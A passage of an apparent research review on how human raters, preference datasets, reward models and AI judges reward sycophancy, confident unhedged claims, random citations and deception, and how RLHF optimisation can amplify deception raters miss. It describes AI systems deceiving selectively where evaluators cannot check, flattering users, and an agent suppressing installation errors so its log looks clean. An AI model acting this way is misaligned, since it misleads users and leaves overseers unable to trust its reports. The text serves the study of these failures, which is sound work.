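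Hedges can help people a lot if they appear on responses that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the responses known to be wrong. People's acceptance of those responses fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 landed on correct responses, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. If an honest model often misjudges what it knows, its hedges could lower raters' approval without helping them much.

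### Admitting ignorance

People sometimes choose an answer even when they know it is false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, ran four experiments with 300 American users. In one, participants compared two ChatGPT answers about a recent event. They were told that one contained false information and that in the other ChatGPT admitted it might not know about the event. Participants preferred the false answer in 69.6% of comparisons. In another experiment, one version of an answer used bold, underlining and grey crossed-out text to distinguish true statements from false ones. Participants preferred the unmarked version 60% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 61%).

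The other two experiments repeated these comparisons, but after choosing an answer, participants had to say whether a particular sentence in it was true. A mistake meant a 30-second wait. Preference for the unmarked version fell to 51%, but preference for the false answer over one that admitted ignorance barely changed, at 68.3%. The markings helped participants judge the sentence, which gave them a reason to choose the marked version. Those who chose the false answer already knew it was false, and 85% of them judged the sentence correctly.

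The researchers had told these participants which answer was false, so they weren't deceived. Their choices may reflect other features of the answers. Several found the unmarked version neater than the alternative, which was full of crossed-out text. The honest alternative to the false answer contained no useful information, much like the apology that Anthropic's reward model scored lower than a misleading account of the Electoral College. Participants also said that accuracy mattered more to them than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it said it didn't know.

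Each participant made five choices, so the results are less certain than if every choice had come from a different person. If each participant's five choices were counted as one, the preference for false answers over admitted ignorance would still be clearly above chance, but the preference for unmarked answers would not.

### Agreement and flattery

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic advice that people rated 9% higher differed from the other advice in substance. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the tone. They took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy, and used a model to make the answers more flattering and agreeable. Human raters were split about evenly between the flattering and plain versions, while AI judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to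 85% of the time.

One explanation is that people enjoy hearing that they are right but don't much care for compliments. Another is that these raters were reading flattery aimed at someone else, whoever had asked about modern art, and it might have worked better on that person.

Reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of individual pairs, so they hadn't learned people's preferences very well.

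Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They kept the candidate answers to factual questions the same and changed the user's message, using only questions for which a reward model normally ranked the correct answer first. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers could reduce the bias against hedging by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. The same technique couldn't remove agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This bias is probably hard to separate from good judgement because agreeing with the user is often correct.

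### Detail and citations

The misleading model in the study by Costello and colleagues scored higher for new information, perhaps partly because it could invent evidence where an honest model would have run out. Citations are the clearest example, because they suggest that a claim has evidence behind it even to a reader who never opens them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. They may have found problems, or people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check.

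The same weakness appears in real votes. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' choices between AI answers with web sources. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning a vote almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as citations that supported a claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

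Raters of scientific answers seem more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging such answers preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

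The contrast may be due to expertise, the kind of fault, or both. A rater can spot a citation that is missing from the reference list by looking only at the answer, but has to read a real article to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Most raters would probably accept a deceptive answer that cites real but irrelevant sources.

### Length and formatting

Formatting strongly affects which answer people choose, even when the content stays the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that they differed mainly in whether they used a list. Models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as reward models did. The preference is weaker in ordinary preference data, where answers differ in many ways. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a structured format, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

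Formatting can also reverse a judgement. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 chose one of two answers, then chose the other once bold text or lists were added to it. In one example, the answer GPT-4 first chose had greater depth and drew on religious, literary and philosophical sources.

Length also sways raters, although its effect depends on who is judging. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. Longer answers were also more likely to win on several voting sites, though the association was weaker in SciArena (coefficient 0.14) than in the general site Chatbot Arena (0.25) or Search Arena (0.33).

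Developers have known about the bias towards longer answers for years, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct answer that was either concise or padded to about 480 words. An older model was much better at picking the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded. They sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

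Neither preference clearly favours deception. A candid reply about the laptop needs an extra sentence to mention the battery, so raters who prefer longer answers might slightly favour it, while a reward model that penalises length might favour the reply that leaves the battery out. But a deceptive answer can also be lengthened with invented detail.

| Feature changed while the rest stayed much the same | Effect on people | Effect on reward models or AI judges | When honesty rules it out |
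|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | More trust | Higher scores | The model is unsure |
| Flattering tone | No clear preference | AI judges favour it; reward models choose it about as often as people do | The praise is undeserved |
| Agreement with the user's stated answer | Not tested in these studies | Higher scores, often even when the user is wrong | The user is wrong |
| Citations | More trust, even if random | Not tested in these studies | No source supports the claim |
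| Longer explanation | More trust | Mixed | Rarely |
| Lists | Strong preference | Strong preference | Never |

### Time, checking and consequences

Annotators often work in conditions that make these features more influential. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues paid 50 cents for a task that included five pairs and took about three minutes, or around 35 seconds per pair. At that speed, an annotator can see that an answer is confident and tidy but can't investigate its claims.

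More time alone might not help raters much. Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a correlation of only 0.10 between how long people took to judge claims and how accurate they were. When people had only an AI's explanation to work from, the correlation was −0.54. Difficult claims probably take longer to judge, so this doesn't mean that people should have hurried, but spending longer on a persuasive explanation doesn't replace evidence from other sources.

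People find it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones without looking anything up. Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's ordinary explanations and rate their confidence in its answers. People rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, so its explanations left out most of its useful information about which answers were doubtful. A conversational style may make wrong answers even harder to spot if it discourages people from checking.

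General impressions can also affect judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question as an attention check. The crowdworkers rated these answers as less factual, although irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. Raters may likewise judge an answer to be more factual than it is because it makes a good impression.

Annotators also rarely learn what happened to someone who followed the advice. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in a 50-round version of their game, in which participants lost a point for relying on a wrong answer. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, participants learned to use them and made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers stated with certainty in the first 20 rounds. In the rounds where confidence matched accuracy, this group made the right decision only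 86% of the time. A group that saw five correct answers with needless hedges recovered fully, reaching 98% in the later rounds.

Only 25 people were recruited for each group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but overconfidence seems to have done more lasting damage than needless hedging. An annotator who rates one answer and moves on never experiences that damage. They can see a hedge immediately and penalise it, but nothing shows them that a confident claim was wrong.

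### Raters without a settled view

The features of an answer may matter most when raters have no firm preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had scored the same or similar material more than once. They used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful requests are. One PRISM annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

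Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the nearly identical pairs in PRISM. The figure for PluriHarms was 36%, which overstates the problem because some of the paired requests differed in how harmful they were. Among requests with equivalent meanings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

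Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness may explain only some of them. Demographic and psychological traits didn't predict who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't easily screen out such annotators in advance.

Inconsistency also seemed to be linked to lower harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of this pattern.

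The study used scores for single items and didn't test deception. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse answers are probably more stable. Judgements are more likely to be unstable when the criteria are vague or the rater has never thought about the question, as with advice on someone else's family quarrel.

Whether unstable judgements favour deception depends on how raters choose when they have no view. Suppose that 60% of raters consider the laptop replies carefully and choose the candid one 80% of the time. If the other 40% have no view and pick at random, the candid reply's lead narrows, but it still wins 68% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the 40% instead always pick the silent reply because it sounds more confident, the candid reply wins only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). A reward model trained on those choices would score the silent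 reply slightly higher, even though raters who had a view usually chose the candid one.

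## What preference datasets and AI judges reward

A preference that raters show in an experiment affects training only if it also appears in the comparisons that developers collect. Developers choose the annotators, write their instructions and decide which answers to compare. Many also use AI judges alongside people or instead of them.

### Instructions to annotators

Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reward model on contractors' comparisons of answers. They asked the contractors to consider truthfulness but to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

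It is unclear how much this mattered for deception. The researchers' example of a conflict is a user who asks for something harmful, and a helpful answer to that request can be entirely true. InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising, but the prompts for those tasks usually include the source text, so raters can check the answer against it. Raters have no such text when they judge an answer about an unfamiliar laptop.

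In HH-RLHF, the public "helpful and harmless" dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They seem to have done little fact-checking, although they were told that lying isn't helpful. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, users vote between two models' answers by their own standards, which may include accuracy, tone or formatting.

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, has much stricter quality control. Meta collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour and went through a training phase and attention tests. They chose the answer they preferred from a set of four and explained 44% of their choices in writing, and people then audited the explanations.

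These measures should catch careless annotators, but an attentive annotator who believes a false claim could pass all of them. In one published explanation, the annotator praises an answer about child development for its "measured advice", which is a sensible reason to like an answer but doesn't show whether the advice was correct.

### Testing a dataset for a bias

The simplest way to test a dataset for a bias is to label each answer for some feature, such as agreement with the user, and count how often the preferred answer has more of it. This count can mislead if agreeable answers also tend to be longer or better written, because raters may be rewarding those qualities instead. It can also mislead if the feature is only sometimes a fault, since a rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a correct user is making a good choice.

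Sharma and colleagues dealt with the problem of overlapping features in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness, authority and agreement with the user. Each feature got a value of 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. A statistical model then estimated a weight for each feature:

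P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w1f1 + w2f2 + … + w23f23)))

where each f is a feature's value and each w is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap written as a sum of features. The method estimates what each feature adds when the others are equal.

No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with the most valuable feature would win about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Together, though, the features predicted 71.3% of choices the model hadn't seen. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data was about 72% accurate.

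Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that most increased an answer's chance of being preferred, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some of the researchers' checks. Truthfulness also increased that chance, and it conflicts with agreeing with the user only when the user is wrong.

Both results depend on how GPT-4 interpreted the features. It judged truthfulness by reading the answers, so a false claim that fooled both GPT-4 and the annotator would have counted as a win for truthfulness. This could make the data look more favourable to truth than it was. The questions about agreement covered the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so they could also count answers that weren't sycophantic, such as recommending a light laptop to a shopper who asked for one.

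### Agreement with users who are right or wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate good agreement from bad. They took up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded examples.

An AI grader classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or something else. It then scored each answer on a seven-point scale from 0 (strongly challenging the user) to 6 (explicitly validating them). An answer that left out relevant concerns scored 4, one point above a neutral answer.

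The main measure, the gap, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column below gives the more agreeable answer's win rate, excluding ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
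| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, partly because ties are so common. But a reward model learns nothing about agreement from tied pairs, so the win rate without ties better indicates what it could learn. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the win rate of 59% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36, compared with 0.1 in Community Alignment. Other qualities of the agreeable answers may explain some of this preference, since the study, unlike the 2023 regression, didn't control for length or writing quality.

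They also report that the preferred answer was the single most agreeable of the four in only 5.3% of Community Alignment's choices. How strongly this counts against a preference for agreement depends on how often one answer was more agreeable than all the others. With so many ties, even annotators who always favored agreement might produce a low figure.

Splitting the pairs by the validity of the user's claim shows where raters rewarded agreement.

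| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the theory that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter people. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral claims, where agreeing was most misleading.

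In one example that the researchers used to test their grader, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings online. A good answer sympathises but objects to the fake reviews, while a sycophantic one tells the tenant that posting across platforms is just sharing what happened.

The +23.4% figure may be imprecise. The researchers reported only categories with more than 100 comparisons, and a category close to that minimum would have a margin of error of about ±13 points.

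The gap also depended on how open the user seemed to criticism. When users made valid claims and seemed to want validation, it was +21.8% in Chatbot Arena, +19.3% in HH-RLHF and +8.6% in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5%). The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

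### When only one answer is at fault

The grader also flagged answers that endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. This measure is closer to deception than the agreeableness score, because such answers can leave the user with a false belief. The gaps were +2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment.

These gaps look small mainly because the grader flagged both answers or neither in more than 80% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, it flagged only the preferred answer for wrongly agreeing with the user in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer in 6.4%. So when exactly one answer was flagged, raters chose it 58% of the time. The figure was 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

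Raters were harder on answers that challenged a user who was right. When only one of the two answers made that mistake, it won 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. A model that can't tell whether the user is right would do better with these raters by agreeing. Training on these preferences could teach sycophancy even if raters didn't particularly like it.

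The grader's mistakes add uncertainty. It matched human judgements about 92% of the time on 299 examples labelled by the researchers, but three AI graders matched each other less often on the preference data. Any two of them gave the same verdict 71% to 78% of the time on whether an answer had wrongly agreed with the user, and only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether the two tied. All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. If their errors were random, the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones.

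It is unclear why Community Alignment stands out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have seen their role differently, since the project was designed to study diverse values. The answers were also produced differently. For the first turn of each conversation, Meta asked one model for three answers representing diverse values and added an ordinary answer from its own model, Llama, whereas Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, one of which may be generally more agreeable. This could explain why Community Alignment has more ties, but it doesn't obviously explain why its annotators were nearly indifferent when answers did differ in agreeableness.

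Three of the researchers who audited Community Alignment, Meta's preference dataset, had also helped create it, though not all their results favor it. Among its American annotators, the gap was +10.1% when users made invalid factual claims and +3.4% when they made valid ones. The figure for invalid claims is based on 375 comparisons from about 125 choices, so it could be due to chance.

### Validation and vague advice

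In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler ways an answer can protect a user's self-image: validating the user's feelings or point of view, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing without questioning its assumptions. They used GPT-4o to label answers to 1,445 requests for advice from LMSYS, UltraFeedback and PRISM, as well as a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

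| Behaviour | Advice: preferred answers | Advice: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Vague guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Validation and vague guidance were significantly more common in preferred answers, but only by 1 to 6 percentage points. Accepting the user's framing made no significant difference. This is arguably the closest of the three behaviours to deception, because an answer that builds on a false assumption leaves the user believing it.

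The preference for vague guidance could be consistent with the evidence that people distrust hedged answers. "You might consider talking to her" is a tactful way to give advice, whereas "I think the battery lasts four hours" expresses doubt about a fact.

These comparisons also didn't separate warranted from unwarranted validation. For example, someone asking how to make friends after having a baby may benefit from hearing that the difficulty is normal. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model, so the results for advice don't reflect only human preferences.

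### Sycophancy from earlier training

Even if preference data rewards sycophancy, it may not be the main source of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

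Before preference training, the models had only been fine-tuned on example answers, yet they scored at least 92% as high on each test as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each piece of training text activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated this direction about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four most sycophantic datasets for each model, by this measure, were all fine-tuning datasets.

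This is good evidence that preference training added little sycophancy to these models. The comparison of training data is less convincing, because preference training learns from the difference between two answers. If both are equally sycophantic, training on them does not favour sycophancy, however sycophantic the answers are on average. Yang and colleagues did measure the difference, and preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than rejected ones for all three models.

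Preferences may also have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from leading AI models that had already gone through preference training, and a small model trained on their answers could learn their sycophancy. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule this out.

### What an audit of deception would need

Sycophancy is only a partial stand-in for deception. An AI seller can mislead customers who have no opinion about the product, and an AI adviser can steer people away from what they first believed. A shopper who asks whether a laptop suits long days away from a desk hasn't claimed anything, so the Meta audit would have left out that conversation, including the silent reply. Sycophancy also isn't always deceptive, since needless reassurance can leave people's beliefs unchanged.

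An audit could label deception directly, but the result would depend on the definition. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the share of 200 model answers labelled deceptive rose from 23.5% to 30.0% under a stricter definition that could cover partial disclosures and deflections. These labels don't show which answers raters preferred.

Researchers could audit sales conversations about products with known specifications by labeling each answer for false claims, misleading omissions and one-sided presentation. They would then count how often the deceptive answer won in pairs with exactly one deceptive answer. About 780 such pairs would be enough to detect a win rate of 55% with 80% power. In the Meta audit, exactly one answer wrongly agreed with the user in 13% to 20% of pairs. If pairs with exactly one deceptive answer are about as common, researchers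 would need to label between 4,000 and 6,000 pairs.

They would also have to record each answer's length, confidence and agreement with the user. Advice would be harder to audit than sales because it often has no specification sheet to check claims against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer.

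### AI judges as raters

AI judges have supplied some preference data for years. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic trained the preference model for Claude 2, released in 2023, on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. An AI judge can apply a written rubric to thousands of answers, so a badly worded criterion can affect all of them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meaning rubrics could teach sycophancy. They started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and thoroughness, from a catalogue based on real conversations with Claude. They used a version of Claude to find values that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20 of them. Another version, whose instructions didn't mention sycophancy, then wrote a rubric for each value.

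Some of the rubrics discouraged honesty. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The customer focus rubric made satisfaction the main measure and penalised answers that "prioritize abstract accuracy over the user's experience". A judge using that rubric could easily prefer the silent laptop reply to the candid one.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using an AI judge's scores of their answers. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models wrongly agreed with users in 39.88% of tests when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.93% when it emphasised the opposite, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with the value than with its opposite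 in all 20 cases, and the difference was largest for supportiveness (5.98 points).

Emphasising these values added only about 2 points to the rate of wrong agreement, which was 37.89% under a neutral rubric. But the difference between the paired rubrics had grown from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have increased it further.

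The researchers chose values that were likely to cause the problem. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. The original result therefore shows that a rubric can teach sycophancy by accident, but not how often this happens. Larger models and other training methods might also give different results.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that AI judges gave solutions to maths problems higher scores when the solutions contained persuasive language. GPT-4o was the least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2%. Persuasive language also swayed judges when they compared two solutions side by side.

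An answer may not need persuasive language to mislead an AI judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on questions about images, keeping the image, question and answer the same. Ordinary plausible explanations changed the verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate attempts to persuade. Training a judge to distrust persuasive language might therefore do little to stop it from being misled by a plausible explanation of a wrong answer.

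Both studies tested whether judges could recognise correct answers, and correctness is easier to define than whether a sales pitch is misleading. In the simulated helmet sale, the honesty judge gave a fairly high score to a pitch that left out the faulty fastener, so a judge that has the facts may also need a rubric that covers omissions.

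## What models learn from annotators who cannot check the answer

Even when annotators prefer honest answers on average, a model trained on their preferences can learn to recognise the cases where deception works and deceive only in those.

In an invented example, raters compare an honest answer with a deceptive one on many questions. On 30% of the questions they notice the deception, and then they choose the deceptive answer only 10% of the time. On the other 70% they miss it and choose the deceptive answer 60% of the time, because it sounds more confident and leaves out the awkward caveats. Overall, the deceptive answer's win rate is

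0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, or 45%.

A model that deceived only on questions where these raters miss the deception would beat an always-honest model 60% of the time on those questions and 50% on the rest, or 57% overall. Counting wins in an audit would still suggest that the raters prefer honesty, because a model that always deceived would lose to the honest one.

Training can produce this strategy only if the reward model can distinguish questions where raters notice deception from questions where they don't. Otherwise, it learns a single penalty of about 0.2 for deceptive answers, and training discourages deception everywhere. If the reward model can distinguish them, then under the Bradley-Terry formula deceptive answers score 2.2 below honest ones where raters notice and 0.4 above them where raters don't. The distinction is probably not very hard to learn, because the prompt shows the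 subject, and raters will catch a false claim about the capital of France more often than one about the battery of an unfamiliar laptop.

A model could also win more comparisons by changing how it deceives. If the rates at which raters choose noticed and unnoticed deceptions each stay the same, deceptive answers win more than half of all comparisons once raters notice fewer than 20% of them. Replacing false claims with omissions might lower detection that far.

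### Why stronger training can reverse the average

How far the model moves depends on how strongly the developer optimises it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard result about idealised RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this result, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

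Suppose the model in the invented example starts out giving deceptive answers 20% of the time on every question. The formula then gives these rates:

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Deceptive answers where raters miss them | Where raters notice them | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 8% | 19% |
| 1 | 27% | 3% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | under 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 66% | under 1% | 46% |

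Deception falls slightly at first because raters penalise it heavily when they notice it. Once the noticeable kind has almost gone, further training can only increase the kind raters miss. A developer who spot-checked the model with similar raters would see deception fall from 20% to almost nothing in the cases those raters could recognise, while the true rate more than doubled.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for sycophancy. Optimisation increases agreement with users' false beliefs exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, agreement correlates positively with exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimisation. When optimisation is weak, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When it is strong, the highest-scoring answers count for most, so a few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase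 agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

The same is true of best-of-N sampling, which multiplies an answer's chance of being returned by about N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. When N is 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking is almost never returned. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are deceptive. Three quarters of those are clumsy and score worst of all, but the other quarter are convincing enough to fill the top 5% of the ranking. Best-of-16 returns one of the convincing ones whenever at least one of the 16 draws lands in the top 5%, which happens 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16).

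The theory also implies that the risk is small if a model never gives the deceptive answer, because this kind of optimisation then has nothing to amplify. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement with a false belief were common, though far from universal across prompts. Like the Meta audit, the experiments covered only agreement with beliefs that users had expressed or implied.

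### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The rater in the laptop example can read the reply but can't see the battery. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. In its model, the AI chooses actions based on the full state of the world, while a human evaluator sees only an observation of it. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns how good an outcome looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is.

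The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues compare the policy (an AI's rule for deciding what to do) that is truly best for the evaluator with the one that looks best, which standard RLHF would produce with unlimited data. The best-looking policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the truly best one and the evaluator overestimates it by more than they overestimate the truly best one. It shows overjustification if it does worse than the truly best one but the evaluator underestimates it by less, which means the AI has given up some real value to display its good work.

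Their main theorem is that if neither the truly best policy nor the best-looking one is optimal by the other's standard, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the difference between them grows. That can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

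In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent is supposed to install graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA, and the evaluator reads a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the agent can add a command that suppresses errors. A log with no mention of CUDA is then ambiguous, because the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried to install it.

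Whether RLHF rewards hiding an error can depend on the evaluator's trust, as some invented values show. Let skipping CUDA be worth 0, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −2, since the user won't know that anything needs fixing. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure will value it at −0.2, above the −1 for an honest error message. RLHF would then favour suppressing the error, and the evaluator would overestimate the value of each hidden failure by 1.8. An evaluator would prefer the error message only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%. The silent reply about the laptop benefits from the same kind of trust.

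Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and a suspicious evaluator takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the job. RLHF then favours turning on a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave a household analogy in *33*, a podcast episode about the paper hosted by Filan. A child who has to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the furniture, which is deceptive inflation, or keep carrying the broom past parents who are trying to watch television, which is overjustification. Emmons accepts Filan's suggestion that overjustification is a kind of tax on being cautious about deception, and doesn't regard it as a new danger.

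These definitions don't require the AI to intend anything or to have a theory of what the evaluator believes. As Emmons explained, the AI only has to learn, by trial and error, a behaviour that earns approval by giving people a false picture. The theory therefore avoids having to work out what a language model believes, but it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake that training happened to reward.

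Accurate beliefs about how well the AI had done would remove both problems. But careful reasoning doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, since even a perfect reasoner can't judge work they can't observe. Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could compensate by building the evaluator's beliefs into the training. RLHF with this correction found the best policy in three of four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed to find it. The correction needed exact knowledge of the simulated evaluator's beliefs, which no developer has for real annotators. It also can't recover information missing from the evaluator's choices. If two outcomes always look identical, no number of comparisons will show how much more the evaluator would value one of them.

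The theorem shows that an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. It assumes unlimited comparisons, an AI that optimises perfectly, and an evaluator who doesn't learn how the AI tends to behave. Real annotators might grow suspicious of logs that are always clean. They also make mistakes that the theory leaves out, such as being swayed by length or tone.

### Early experiments with misconceptions

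Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that Anthropic's preference data somewhat rewarded agreeing with users. They also tested how well people and a reward model resist a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true. One of the easiest was that sound can travel through a vacuum, and one of the hardest was that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment.

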